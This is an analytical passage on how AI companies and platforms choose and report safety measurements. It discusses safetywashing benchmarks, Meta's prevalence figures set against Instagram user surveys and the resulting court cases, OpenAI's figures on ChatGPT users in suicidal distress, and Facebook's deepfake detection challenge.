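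Company employees also led teams. MLCommons' *AI Safety Working Group*, a page from when version 1.0 was in development, lists Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (a think tank) and Eleonora Presani of Meta as the two leaders of the team responsible for the hazard categories. The grading team had five leaders: Frase, Mattson (also a senior engineer at Google), two people from Microsoft and one from Sony AI.

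The companies could therefore have influenced the list, but no published evidence shows that any of them kept a harm off it. Some evidence suggests that they did not avoid awkward subjects. The list includes privacy, defamation and intellectual property, over which AI developers have faced lawsuits. Version 0.5 tested only 7 of the 13 hazards it named, whereas version 1.0 tests all 12 of its categories.

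But this kind of influence would be hard to see. The working group chose its hazards by consensus, so a proposal that one large member disliked could be dropped in discussion without a vote. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the process had no public comment period. A comment period might have left a record of harms that outsiders wanted to add.

MLCommons responds to a question about conflicts of interest on its website by citing its directors' legal duties, the open process and the outside prompt suppliers, and it sees "little to no long-term incentive to 'cheat'". These are reasonable answers to the worry that the benchmark favours one member over another, since the other members would object. They do not address the risk that the benchmark leaves out a harm that every AI company would prefer not to measure. Only the academics and civil society members would have a reason to insist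 on measuring it, and the public record does not show whether they tried.

### Safety benchmarks that mostly measure ability

A company that reports results on existing benchmarks can choose a harm it expects to shrink anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for safety benchmarks that make this possible. They define safetywashing as presenting improvements in a model's general ability as progress on safety.

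They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the scores on the same scale, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that separates the models most. This one combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score. The team then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, counting a higher result as safer. Spearman's correlation measures how well two such rankings agree. If there are no ties, it is

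correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. Identical rankings give 100 percent and exactly opposite ones give −100 percent. The tests of ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so a safety benchmark at that level was hardly a separate measurement. The team called anything under 40 percent low.

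| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral judgements | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
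| Human Jailbreaks | Resists attacks written by people | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general ability. A company has a reason to prefer these, because its score on TruthfulQA, for example, will tend to rise with each larger model even if nobody there works on safety. On the biological weapons test, the same progress makes the product look more dangerous.

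The bias benchmark BBQ is an example of such a choice. In half of its questions, the text does not contain the answer, and a biased model fills the gap with a stereotype. In the other half, the text contains the answer, so the task is closer to reading comprehension. The correlation with capability was −37 percent for the first half and 77 percent for the second. BBQ's creators included the second half as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind presented results on that half as a safety measure.

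Ren and colleagues believe that companies report such benchmarks to look responsible, especially under pressure from the public or regulators. Their correlations show which benchmarks would serve that purpose, but don't test why a company picked one. They think academics are tempted too, and describe ordinary AI research as safety work to win grants. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and some had helped create benchmarks in the study. ETHICS was one of these, so they did not obviously favor their own work.

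A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit, though a company should not credit its safety work for the improvement. The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety, which would produce a correlation even on a good safety test. A low correlation may only mean that the test is poor.

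The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so its exact figures are out of date. Later work has found related problems. Branford and Kraft cite a 2025 review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all. According to Stanford HAI, most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety. A test on which nearly every product scores well does little to show which one is safer, but it gives every company a good score to advertise.

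Stanford HAI also describes studies in which reducing one harm increased another. In one, a technique for protecting privacy made image recognition models less fair and cut their accuracy by up to 33 percentage points. A company that reported only the privacy result would be telling the truth but leaving out the losses in fairness and accuracy.

### What benchmark developers say about their use

The people who build public safety benchmarks might know whether companies use them mainly for publicity. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five safety benchmark developers for about an hour each between November 2025 and January 2026. Four worked in industry at the time and one in academia, and their benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language. Three of the researchers read all the transcripts and grouped the answers into themes.

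The five developers wanted their benchmarks to track progress, compare models and hold companies to account, but they often did not know whether anyone used them. One put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether other developers had adopted it, and he lost the incentive to keep it up to date. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark after publication.

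The industry participants did not use published benchmarks for their own safety decisions. They relied on internal testing, including deliberate attempts to make the product misbehave, records of what users did, and user feedback. One interviewee thought that companies often developed and publicised safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign", so that they could say their product was fine. Another worried that benchmarks gave developers "a false sense" of safety, because she had often found the benchmarks lacking.

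The study interviewed only five people, recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media, so it cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers also warn that interviewees may want to appear competent, though admitting that nobody may use your benchmark does not obviously make you look competent. The most useful finding is that companies have internal tests that resemble real use more closely than public tests do. These internal tests are more likely to detect harms that nobody thought of in advance, but companies seldom share them. A reader who sees only a benchmark score can ask what else the company tested before release and which harms it found.

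The interviews also suggest that a benchmark's designers may leave out a harm for the innocent reason that their experts cannot agree on it. The developer working on mental health said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm, despite training sessions and several rounds of labelling. Another interviewee saw such disagreement as real information about how people's views of safety differ, and wanted benchmarks to include the whole range of opinion.

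### Facebook's responsible AI team

A company can also narrow the question before anyone designs a test, by deciding what its safety staff will work on. Karen Hao described an example in *MIT Technology Review* in 2021, Facebook's responsible AI team. The team grew out of a group that Facebook set up in 2018, after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of users. The team concentrated on algorithmic bias and built a tool to check whether Facebook's models were equally accurate for different groups of people. Its remit did not include misinformation, although critics had said for years that Facebook's algorithms spread it.

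Hao argued that this division suited the company. Work on bias could help Facebook avoid regulation and answer complaints that it treated American conservatives unfairly. But tackling misinformation threatened its growth, because false and divisive posts often attracted attention. Facebook replied that other teams dealt with misinformation.

Facebook did have such teams, so the gap in one team's responsibilities does not prove the company ignored the problem. But those other teams' measurements need the same check. Counting the false posts Facebook removed would not answer the critics, who wanted to know how much its own ranking system had helped those posts spread.

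## Checking what is counted: harmful views or harmed people

A count of removed posts is a poor measure of harm, because it rises both when a platform gets better at finding abuse and when there is more abuse to find. Facebook (2021) admitted a related weakness in one of its own figures, the share of removed hate speech that its software had found before any user complained. That share had grown from 23.6 percent to more than 97 percent, but it did not measure how much hate speech the company had missed. Facebook therefore preferred prevalence, the share of views that went to rule-breaking content.

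Prevalence counts views, whereas a user survey counts people, so the two can give very different impressions of the same product. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that content breaking its rules on suicide and self-injury made up less than 0.05 percent of views. In an internal survey of Instagram users in 2021, 6.7 percent said they had seen someone self-harm, or threaten to, on the app in the previous seven days. The second number is more than 130 times the first. A group of American states cited the gap as evidence that Meta had misled the public, although both numbers can be correct.

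### How Meta estimates prevalence

Meta takes a sample of the occasions on which someone saw a piece of content. Reviewers then check each sampled item against the company's rules, and the company works out:

prevalence = sampled views of rule-breaking content / all sampled views

Facebook (2019) compares estimating prevalence from a sample of views to testing the air for nitrogen dioxide. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one view, so the figure gives most weight to what people see. The sample also includes posts that nobody reported and posts that reviewers had wrongly left up. This is a strength, because a company cannot lower its prevalence figure by looking less hard for abuse.

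The main statistical difficulty is that violations are rare. At a prevalence of 0.05 percent, a random sample of 10,000 views would contain about five violations on average, but could easily contain three or seven by chance. Meta gives only an upper limit for the rarest kinds of content, which is why its self-injury figure is "less than" 0.05 percent.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a way to get more from the same amount of checking. Software first guesses which views are risky, the system samples those more heavily, and a correction then restores each group to its true weight. With two groups, the sum is:

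prevalence = (risky share of views × violation rate there) + (other share × violation rate there)

Suppose the software marks 1 percent of views as risky. Checkers look at 1,000 risky views and 1,000 of the rest, and find 300 violations in the first group and one in the second. The estimated prevalence is then 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.4 percent. A quarter of that estimate comes from the one violation in the second group, so a different verdict on that post would cut the estimate to 0.3 percent.

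In the paper's system, an AI model labels the content, and staff test it on examples with known answers. Small error rates can greatly distort the reported prevalence, whether the labeller is an AI model or a person. If the true prevalence is 0.05 percent and the labeller wrongly labels one acceptable view in 1,000 as a violation, the reported figure triples to 0.15 percent. If the labeller instead misses half of the violations and makes no other errors, the reported figure falls to 0.025 percent.

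The comparison with air pollution fails because Meta writes the rules that decide what counts as harassment, whereas nitrogen dioxide is the same gas whoever measures it. If the company relaxes a rule, prevalence falls even though users see exactly the same posts, and this can happen without anyone at the company intending it.

The definition can leave out much of the bullying on a platform. Meta first published figures for the prevalence of bullying in November 2021, at 14 to 15 views in every 10,000 on Facebook and 5 to 6 on Instagram. According to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Initial Estimate Of Bullying On Platform* (2021), these figures covered only cases that the company could judge without further information, such as a report from the user. But whether "nice photo" is a compliment or a taunt often depends on who wrote it to whom. A year later, Meta's *Q3 One Pager* (2022) gave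 8 views in 10,000 for Facebook and 4 to 5 for Instagram. Facebook's rate had almost halved, which may well reflect a real fall in the kind of bullying that a stranger can recognise.

A low share of views can also be a large number of views. On a platform with 10 billion views a day, 0.05 percent is 5 million. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* notes that Facebook's own researchers, in leaked documents, estimated that the company acted on only 3 to 5 percent of hate speech. Facebook replied by pointing to the low prevalence of hate speech on its platform. The two claims can both be true, because the first is about the share of hate speech that Facebook acts on and the second is about the share of views that are of hate speech.

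Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) lists the requests of an outside review group, including prevalence figures for particular parts of the world and a greater say for users in what the rules forbid. Regional figures matter because a worldwide average can hide a country where the problem is many times worse. The company said it already planned to meet some of the requests but considered a few infeasible.

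### What Instagram's users reported

In the summer of 2021, Instagram's researchers ran a survey based on the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, or BEEF. They asked each person about five issues chosen at random from their list of 22. For each issue, a person could answer "yes, during the last 7 days", "yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "no". The researchers then picked one recent experience and asked how often it had happened, where in the app, who was responsible and how it had felt.

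The best-known result is that 51.6 percent of respondents had experienced at least one issue in the past week. This number is easy to misread because the list of issues included too many advertisements, trouble posting a picture and the app freezing, as well as bullying, unwanted sexual advances and self-harm. Saying that about half of Instagram's users had a bad experience of some kind is a much weaker claim than saying that half were harmed.

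The other misreading makes the figure look too small. Since each person answered about only five issues, the share who had experienced at least one of all 22 must have been higher. If the issues were unrelated to one another, it would be about

1 − (1 − 0.516)^(22/5) ≈ 96%

In reality, people who encounter one problem often encounter others, so the true figure would lie between the two. "At least one" totals depend on how many things the researchers ask about, so the figures for separate issues are more useful.

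Among people aged 13 to 15, 54.1 percent reported at least one issue, compared with 31.2 percent of those aged 45 or over. The youngest group also had the highest rates for 8 of the 22 issues. The most widely quoted figures for this age group come from an email that Arturo Bejar sent to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in October 2021. Bejar had led Facebook's work on user safety as an engineering director until 2015, and he returned as a consultant for Instagram from 2019 to 2021.

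The email's figures have the wrong denominator. As Bejar (2023), in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, explains, they are shares of the teenagers who had at least one bad experience, not of all teenagers. Multiplying them by 54.1 percent gives a rough correction:

| Reported by users aged 13 to 15 for the past week | Figure in the email | Approximate share of all users that age |
|---|---|---|
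| Felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | 39.4% | 21% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 24.4% | 13% |
| Were the target of bullying | 21.8% | 12% |

Other results from the survey support the lower numbers. In this age group, 27.4 percent of girls and 14.6 percent of boys felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts, and the midpoint of those two is 21 percent. For bullying, the rates were 8.6 percent for girls and 14.4 percent for boys. Quoting the email's figures as shares of all young teenagers overstates the harm by nearly a factor of two, though 13 percent in a single week is still about one young teenager in eight. Bejar got the email's figures from the company's researchers, and he pointed out the problem with them himself when he gave the documents to the US Senate.

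The survey could also detect harms that a count of views measures poorly. Of the people who had received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6 percent said it happened in private messages, and 93.8 percent did not know the sender. A threatening message is meant for one reader, so even if a platform includes private messages in its count, the message adds only one view to a total of billions, however much it harms the person who opens it.

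The researchers also used the survey to test whether Instagram's safety work was helping. The company had withheld the well-being team's recent changes from one group of users, and the researchers compared that group's answers with everyone else's. People with the changes reported fewer disturbing images and less trouble posting, but more worry about privacy. The researchers found no significant difference on the other issues they compared. A survey like this is worth running partly because its results can embarrass the teams whose work it tests.

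### Why both numbers can be true

Suppose that 0.05 percent of views on Instagram are of rule-breaking content about self-injury, and that each view is an independent draw with the same risk. The chance that any one view is harmless is 1 − 0.0005. The chance that all of a person's *n* views are harmless is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of seeing at least one harmful item is

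1 − (1 − 0.0005)^*n*

If 0.05 percent of views are of harmful posts, a person's chance of seeing at least one reaches 6.7 percent after about 139 views. Someone who looks at 20 posts a day passes that number in a week, so a survey result of 6.7 percent does not contradict a prevalence of 0.05 percent.

| Views in a week | Chance of seeing at least one item |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1% |
| 139 | 6.7% |
| 700 (100 a day) | 30% |
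| 1,400 (200 a day) | 50% |

For heavier users, the formula predicts far more exposure than the survey found. So given Meta's figure, the survey result looks low, if anything, rather than suspiciously high. One explanation is that 0.05 percent was an upper limit. If the true prevalence was 0.01 percent, a person would need about 690 views to reach the same 6.7 percent.

The sum ignores three things, and any of them could change the answer a great deal.

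Meta and its users counted different events. Meta's reviewers judged content against the company's rules, while the survey asked users whether they had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to. A friend's desperate message might count in the survey without breaking a rule, and a banned image that a user scrolled past without noticing would count only towards Meta's prevalence figure. In an internal study with data from 2018, included in Bejar's documents, Facebook users rated "borderline" content, which the rules allowed, as harmful as content that broke them.

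Exposure is also uneven. If 1,000 people each view 1,000 posts in a week, and 500 of those million views are of harmful posts, prevalence is 0.05 percent no matter who sees them. If the harmful views fall at random, about 39 percent of the people see at least one. If the app shows all 500 to the same ten people, because they lingered on similar posts before, only 1 percent see any, but each of them sees 50. For self-harm content, the second pattern is probably more dangerous, and neither prevalence nor a yes-or-no survey would reveal it. In BEEF, people at least reported how many times they had seen something.

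Finally, people tend to remember striking events as more recent than they were, so they may report something from last month as having happened last week. Meta's researchers knew this from TRIPS, an older survey the company ran regularly on Facebook and Instagram, so they included the answer "yes, but more than 7 days ago" for older events. This reduces the error without removing it. People also forget events or feel too ashamed to answer. Only 67.5 percent of BEEF's respondents finished the survey and gave their age, so the results by age could be inaccurate if the others had better or worse experiences.

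### Bejar's argument and Meta's replies

Bejar argued that Meta's rules covered only a small part of what was hurting people, not that the company had calculated prevalence wrongly. In his email to Zuckerberg, he described how his 16-year-old daughter had posted a video about cars and received a comment telling her to get back to the kitchen. The comment upset her but broke no rule, so it would never have appeared in the prevalence figures, however many people read it.

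He also gave Zuckerberg a rough calculation. Of the users who had a bad experience, 1 percent reported it, and the company took down the content in 2 percent of those reports. That is two removals for every 10,000 people with a bad experience. Some of the other 9,998 had only seen too many advertisements, so the calculation exaggerates the company's failure. But it shows that counts of user reports would also miss nearly all bad experiences.

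Bejar wanted Meta to find out what share of the content people experienced as harmful broke its rules, and asked what would follow if the answer was "a single digit percentage". In 2020 he and his team had proposed that Instagram set targets for reducing bad experiences as users defined them, but the company adopted only part of the plan.

In the *Wall Street Journal* article *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), Bejar and a colleague blamed managers who had built their careers on improving prevalence and did not want to hear that the approach wasn't working. If they were right, the conflict of interest began with managers' careers rather than the company's share price. A manager whose performance review depends on one number has a reason to defend it, even against colleagues.

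Meta's spokesman replied that it was "absurd" to see any conflict between surveys and prevalence, and that the company acted on both. The documents partly support this. TRIPS existed before BEEF, and its staff had written that the company sometimes defined problems differently from its users. But Meta could act on both measures internally without telling the public about both, and a parent who read only the enforcement reports would have seen the smaller number.

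According to *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens*, the spokesman also objected that BEEF covered users worldwide and did not precisely define an unwanted advance. The first point matters if someone uses the results to describe American teenagers. The second is true but matters less than it seems to, because the recipient is the best judge of whether an advance was unwanted. The researchers did define bullying, with a list that included insults, threats and exclusion.

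Meta has argued more generally that people's own reports are unreliable. They can overstate or understate harm, but the best remedy is to check them rather than set them aside. A platform could ask people who report a bad experience to point to the post or message, then have reviewers judge it against the rules. This would separate faulty memories from gaps in the rules. The TRIPS team's goals for the following two years included something close to this, a way to connect people's answers to specific pieces of content, which only the company has the data to do.

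### What the states alleged and what the courts decided

In October 2023, a group of states sued Meta in federal court. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), they alleged that Meta illegally collected data on children under 13, designed its apps to encourage excessive use and lied about their safety. In a section of the complaint on prevalence, the states alleged that Meta's regular reports were falsely reassuring, because the company knew from TRIPS and BEEF that users met harmful content far more often than a reader of the reports would think. They compared the figure of less than 0.05 percent with the 6.7 percent from the survey.

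On this theory, the states had to prove only that Meta used a correct figure to create a false impression, not that it had miscounted. Meta denied the allegations and asked the court to decide the case in its favour without a trial. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) refused because the two sides disagreed about facts that mattered to the case. The ruling allowed the claims to go to trial but did not decide whether they were true. The trial began in August 2026 and ended in a settlement within days, so the jury never decided whether the prevalence figures had misled anyone.

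A separate case in New Mexico did reach a verdict. The state sued in December 2023, also alleging that Meta had made false statements about safety. In March 2026, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. CBS News reported that the jurors worked through a checklist of things Meta had allegedly failed to disclose, including what it knew about the prevalence of content about teen suicide. The verdict is relevant to the gap between the company's internal and public figures, but the total penalty does not show how much weight the jury gave that gap.

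In the second half of the case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided without a jury whether Meta's apps were a public nuisance. On 6 August 2026, he ruled that they were (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). He called the apps "a significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers (quoted in Hendrix, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, 2026) and ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards treatment and prevention. Meta disagreed with the ruling and told Fox Business that it would appeal (*New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*, 2026).

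Nathaniel Lubin, one of the state's experts, testified that Meta's enforcement reports measure how well the company detects violations, not how common harm is, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026). This is an expert's opinion, not a finding of the court. It fairly describes the number of posts removed and the share that software found first. It fits prevalence less well, because the sample includes violations that the company failed to detect. The better objection to prevalence is that Meta's rules define what counts as a violation.

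To estimate the harm, the judge relied on a count of people from a source that Meta did not control. Zachary Ward, another of the state's experts, used New Mexico's own survey of young people to estimate an attributable fraction, the share of cases that would not exist without the exposure. He concluded that 21 percent of children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had one without social media, and that this 21 percent made up one in ten of all children that age. These figures imply that nearly half of the age group had a mental health concern (10 / 0.21 ≈ 48 percent).

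Ward's estimate counts harmed people, which prevalence cannot do, but it assumes that the link between social media and poor mental health is causal. It also covers all social media, not only Meta's apps, so the judge reduced part of the payment in line with Meta's share of the market. Meta's expert criticized the analysis, but the judge found the expert's own presentation of the data incomplete.

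The judge refused the state's request for an independent child safety monitor, which leaves Meta in charge of what to count. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory. The judge accepted the comparison and found that the state wanted a monitor who would measure the pollutants and also decide which ones to test for and how much of each to allow, which he thought went too far.

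He did order some new reporting. Meta must send the court and the state a progress report twice a year. It must also state what share of child sexual abuse material it detects, and improve that share by at least 5 percent within five years. This is a demanding requirement, because calculating a detection rate means estimating how much material goes undetected. Meta must also show users in New Mexico regular links to its safety pages, including the Transparency Center, its website for enforcement data. Teenagers will see the links every week, but the pages give Meta's own account of its safety.

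### What the settlement makes Meta measure

The federal case ended on 26 August 2026, when Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the settlement is worth up to $17.1 billion. Meta must pay $12 billion regardless, while the other $5 billion or so depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The judge signed the agreement the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The judge's signature made the terms binding but did not establish that the states' allegations were true.

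Most of the terms change the product, for example by adding default limits on teenagers' daily use and a block at night. A few require Meta to measure something. The company must sort users into under-13s, teenagers and adults, and meet set levels of accuracy. It must also give teenagers a better way to report harmful content, and respond to 90 percent of those reports within six hours.

The second target has the same weakness as earlier counts of reports. If only 1 percent of people with a bad experience report it, as Bejar wrote in 2021, Meta could meet the target while responding quickly to fewer than 1 percent of bad experiences. A better reporting tool should raise that share. But the deadline is also easier to meet when fewer reports come in, so anyone judging the result should ask how many reports the company received as well as how quickly it replied.

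Meta and a committee of attorneys general must jointly choose an independent auditor to check whether the company carries out the terms. The auditor will have far more access than outside researchers have had, including to raw data, internal documents and staff, and can take concerns straight to the states. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. The auditor's task is to check whether Meta has put measures such as time limits in place, which does not show whether fewer teenagers receive sexual messages from strangers.

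The public will probably learn little from the audits. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential. None of the terms that the attorneys general and the press have described obliges Meta to repeat the BEEF survey, publish its results or change how it calculates prevalence.

OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that a court order will also forbid Meta from making "false, misleading, or deceptive statements around its safety features". If Meta used a low prevalence figure to suggest that few teenagers meet harmful content, the states could argue that it had broken the order. Meta could easily avoid that argument by publishing the number of people affected beside the share of views.

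### ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning

OpenAI published both kinds of figure for its chatbot ChatGPT in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that 0.15 percent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Signs of suicidal thoughts or intent appeared in 0.05 percent of messages. The company called such conversations extremely rare.

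A reader needs the totals to convert the shares into counts. OpenAI said that month that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI staff and outside economists, reports about 18 billion messages a week in July.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages | Messages a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
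| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

The problem is extremely rare as a share of OpenAI's users, but it involves more than a million people every week. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the share of users, because outsiders could not have worked out the number of people from the share of messages alone.

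The figures of 9 million messages and 1.2 million people use different definitions, so dividing one by the other to get seven or eight messages per person would be wrong. The figure for people covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the one for messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The number of people with any such sign must be higher than 1.2 million, but OpenAI did not publish it.

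The weekly figure is also consistent with a yearly total anywhere from 1.2 million people, if the same people appear every week, to about 62 million, if different people appear in each of the 52 weeks. OpenAI could narrow this range by counting users over a month or a year.

OpenAI warned that small changes in method could change its figures a lot. For example, if the software that looks for signs of suicidal planning wrongly flags one user in 1,000, it adds about 800,000 people to the count. If it misses half of the real cases, the true number is twice the number it finds. The software could wrongly count a novelist who asks for help with a suicide scene and miss a person who hides a plan behind casual questions.

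Even a perfect count would not measure the harm that ChatGPT causes. Many of these people would have been in the same distress without the app, and some may have been better off for talking to it. Harm depends on what the chatbot replied, which OpenAI tested separately. It reported that its updated model behaved as the company wanted in 91 percent of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version.

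Multiplying the remaining 9 percent by 1.2 million would not give the number of people who received a bad answer, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. The company also wrote the standard for a good answer, with advice from clinicians. Those clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time when they graded replies. The most useful missing figure is the number of people in a given week who showed signs of suicidal planning and got a reply that independent clinicians would consider dangerous.

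## Checking what the test data include and leave out

OpenAI's difficult conversations differ from ordinary use, and so do some other test data. Every test set includes some cases and leaves out others, and the score applies only to the cases included.

A reader can check this choice by writing down how the harm occurs in ordinary life, then comparing the data with that description on six points:

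- where the cases came from, and whether anyone staged them (hired suppliers wrote AILuminate's prompts, for instance)
- which people appear in them
- which languages they use
- who labelled them, and by whose definition
- what the makers removed
- whether outsiders can inspect the data

Simple arithmetic shows how much an omission could matter:

overall score = (share covered × score there) + (share left out × score there)

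Suppose a test includes only threats in English, which make up 60 percent of all threats, and a program catches 90 percent of them. The program's overall catch rate could be anywhere from 54 percent, if it catches none of the threats in other languages, to 94 percent, if it catches all of them. This 40-point range equals the share of threats the test leaves out.

A company may leave cases out of its test data because of privacy law, lack of consent, cost, a mistake or its own interest. To help tell these reasons apart, a reader can check what reasons the company gave before it knew the results and whether researchers with no stake in the outcome left out the same cases.

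### Faults that are common with or without a sponsor

Many benchmarks have poor data, whoever makes them. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), which Branford and Kraft cite, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from the proceedings of leading AI conferences. Roughly half gave vague or contested definitions of qualities such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", and 38 percent reused existing benchmarks or exams, which a model may have memorised in training. Only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models, so some of the reported differences could be due to chance.

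Eriksson and colleagues found a similar pattern in older work. They cite a study that found more than 70 percent of the datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other fields. They also report that it is often hard to trace who made a dataset, when and how. One reason is that AI researchers get more credit for building models than for preparing data.

Bean and colleagues' summary does not separate company benchmarks from the rest, so it cannot show whether sponsors do worse. But it does limit what a fault can prove. By Bayes' rule,

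odds after = odds before × (share of self-serving benchmarks with the fault / share of other benchmarks with it)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a sponsor shaped a benchmark to suit itself, and then finds a vague definition in it. If half of all other benchmarks also have one, a vague definition is at most twice as likely in a self-serving benchmark as in another. Finding one therefore raises the odds to 1 to 2 at most, or 33 percent. Finding reused data would raise the probability to about 40 percent at most. A fault that disinterested researchers seldom commit would be much stronger evidence.

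### Facebook's deepfake competition

A deepfake is a realistic video, image or recording that someone has made or altered with AI, often by putting one person's face on another's body. In September 2019 Facebook announced a competition to detect deepfake videos, together with Microsoft, several universities and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. Facebook committed more than $10 million to the competition. Facebook (2019) described the videos to be detected as ones that someone had altered with AI "in order to mislead the viewer".

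The competition tested detection software, not Facebook's own conduct. But Facebook hosts videos, so it had a stake in which deepfakes were treated as the problem and how solvable that problem looked.

*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook made the data. The company filmed 3,426 paid actors talking in ordinary rooms and outdoors, then swapped faces between people who looked alike. Most swaps needed a separate model for each pair of actors. Facebook trained 6,683 of these models, and each took about a day of computing. Time and computing power ran short, so only 960 of the actors appear in the finished dataset, but the abstract gives only the figure of 3,426.

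| Set | Clips | Share fake | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 119,154 | 84% | 486 actors |
| Public test | 4,000 | 50% | 214 other actors |
| Hidden test | 10,000 | 50% | Half from 260 further actors, half from the internet |

More than 2,000 teams entered Meta's Deepfake Detection Challenge. According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the best model on the public test was right 82.56 percent of the time, and the winner on the hidden test was right 65.18 percent of the time. These were different models, so the 17-point gap does not show how far any one model's score fell. The winner had come fourth on the public test, and the runner-up had come 37th. There is also some doubt about what the figures measure, because Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020), published 13 days later, calls them average precision instead of accuracy.

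The paper has a better measure of the winner's fall. For each clip, a model states the probability that the clip is fake, and the organisers calculate

log loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct answer)

Lower scores are better, and a model that answers "50 percent" every time scores 0.69. The winner scored 0.198 on the hidden clips of actors and 0.661 on the clips from the internet. Those scores are equivalent to always giving the correct answer a probability of 82 percent on the actors' clips and 52 percent, barely better than guessing, on the internet clips.

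Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so it makes the winner look a little worse than it was. Another measure, the AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best models reached 0.734 on the internet clips. Dolhansky and colleagues conclude that training on actors does carry over to real deepfakes, and that models which did well on one kind of clip tended to do well on the other. But Fortune (2020) concluded that Facebook's clips probably differed from real deepfakes in subtle ways. Both are right, but anyone who had seen only the results on actors would have badly overestimated how well the software worked.

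Facebook deserves credit for putting the internet clips in the hidden test and publishing the poor results. A sponsor that wanted the problem to look solved could have used only the public test.

The mixture of real and fake clips also makes a test easier than real life. Half of the test clips were fake, whereas Dolhansky and colleagues suggest that fewer than one in a million videos online may be. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine videos. On 5,000 of each, it flags 4,500 fakes and 50 genuine videos, so 99 percent of its alarms are correct. On a million genuine videos and one fake, it raises about 10,000 false alarms to find that one fake. The paper proposes a correction that gives false alarms extra weight:

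weighted precision = fakes caught / (fakes caught + α × false alarms)

Here α is how many times higher the ratio of genuine videos to fakes is in real life than in the test. The organisers still ranked the entrants by log loss because the corrected figure was small and unstable.

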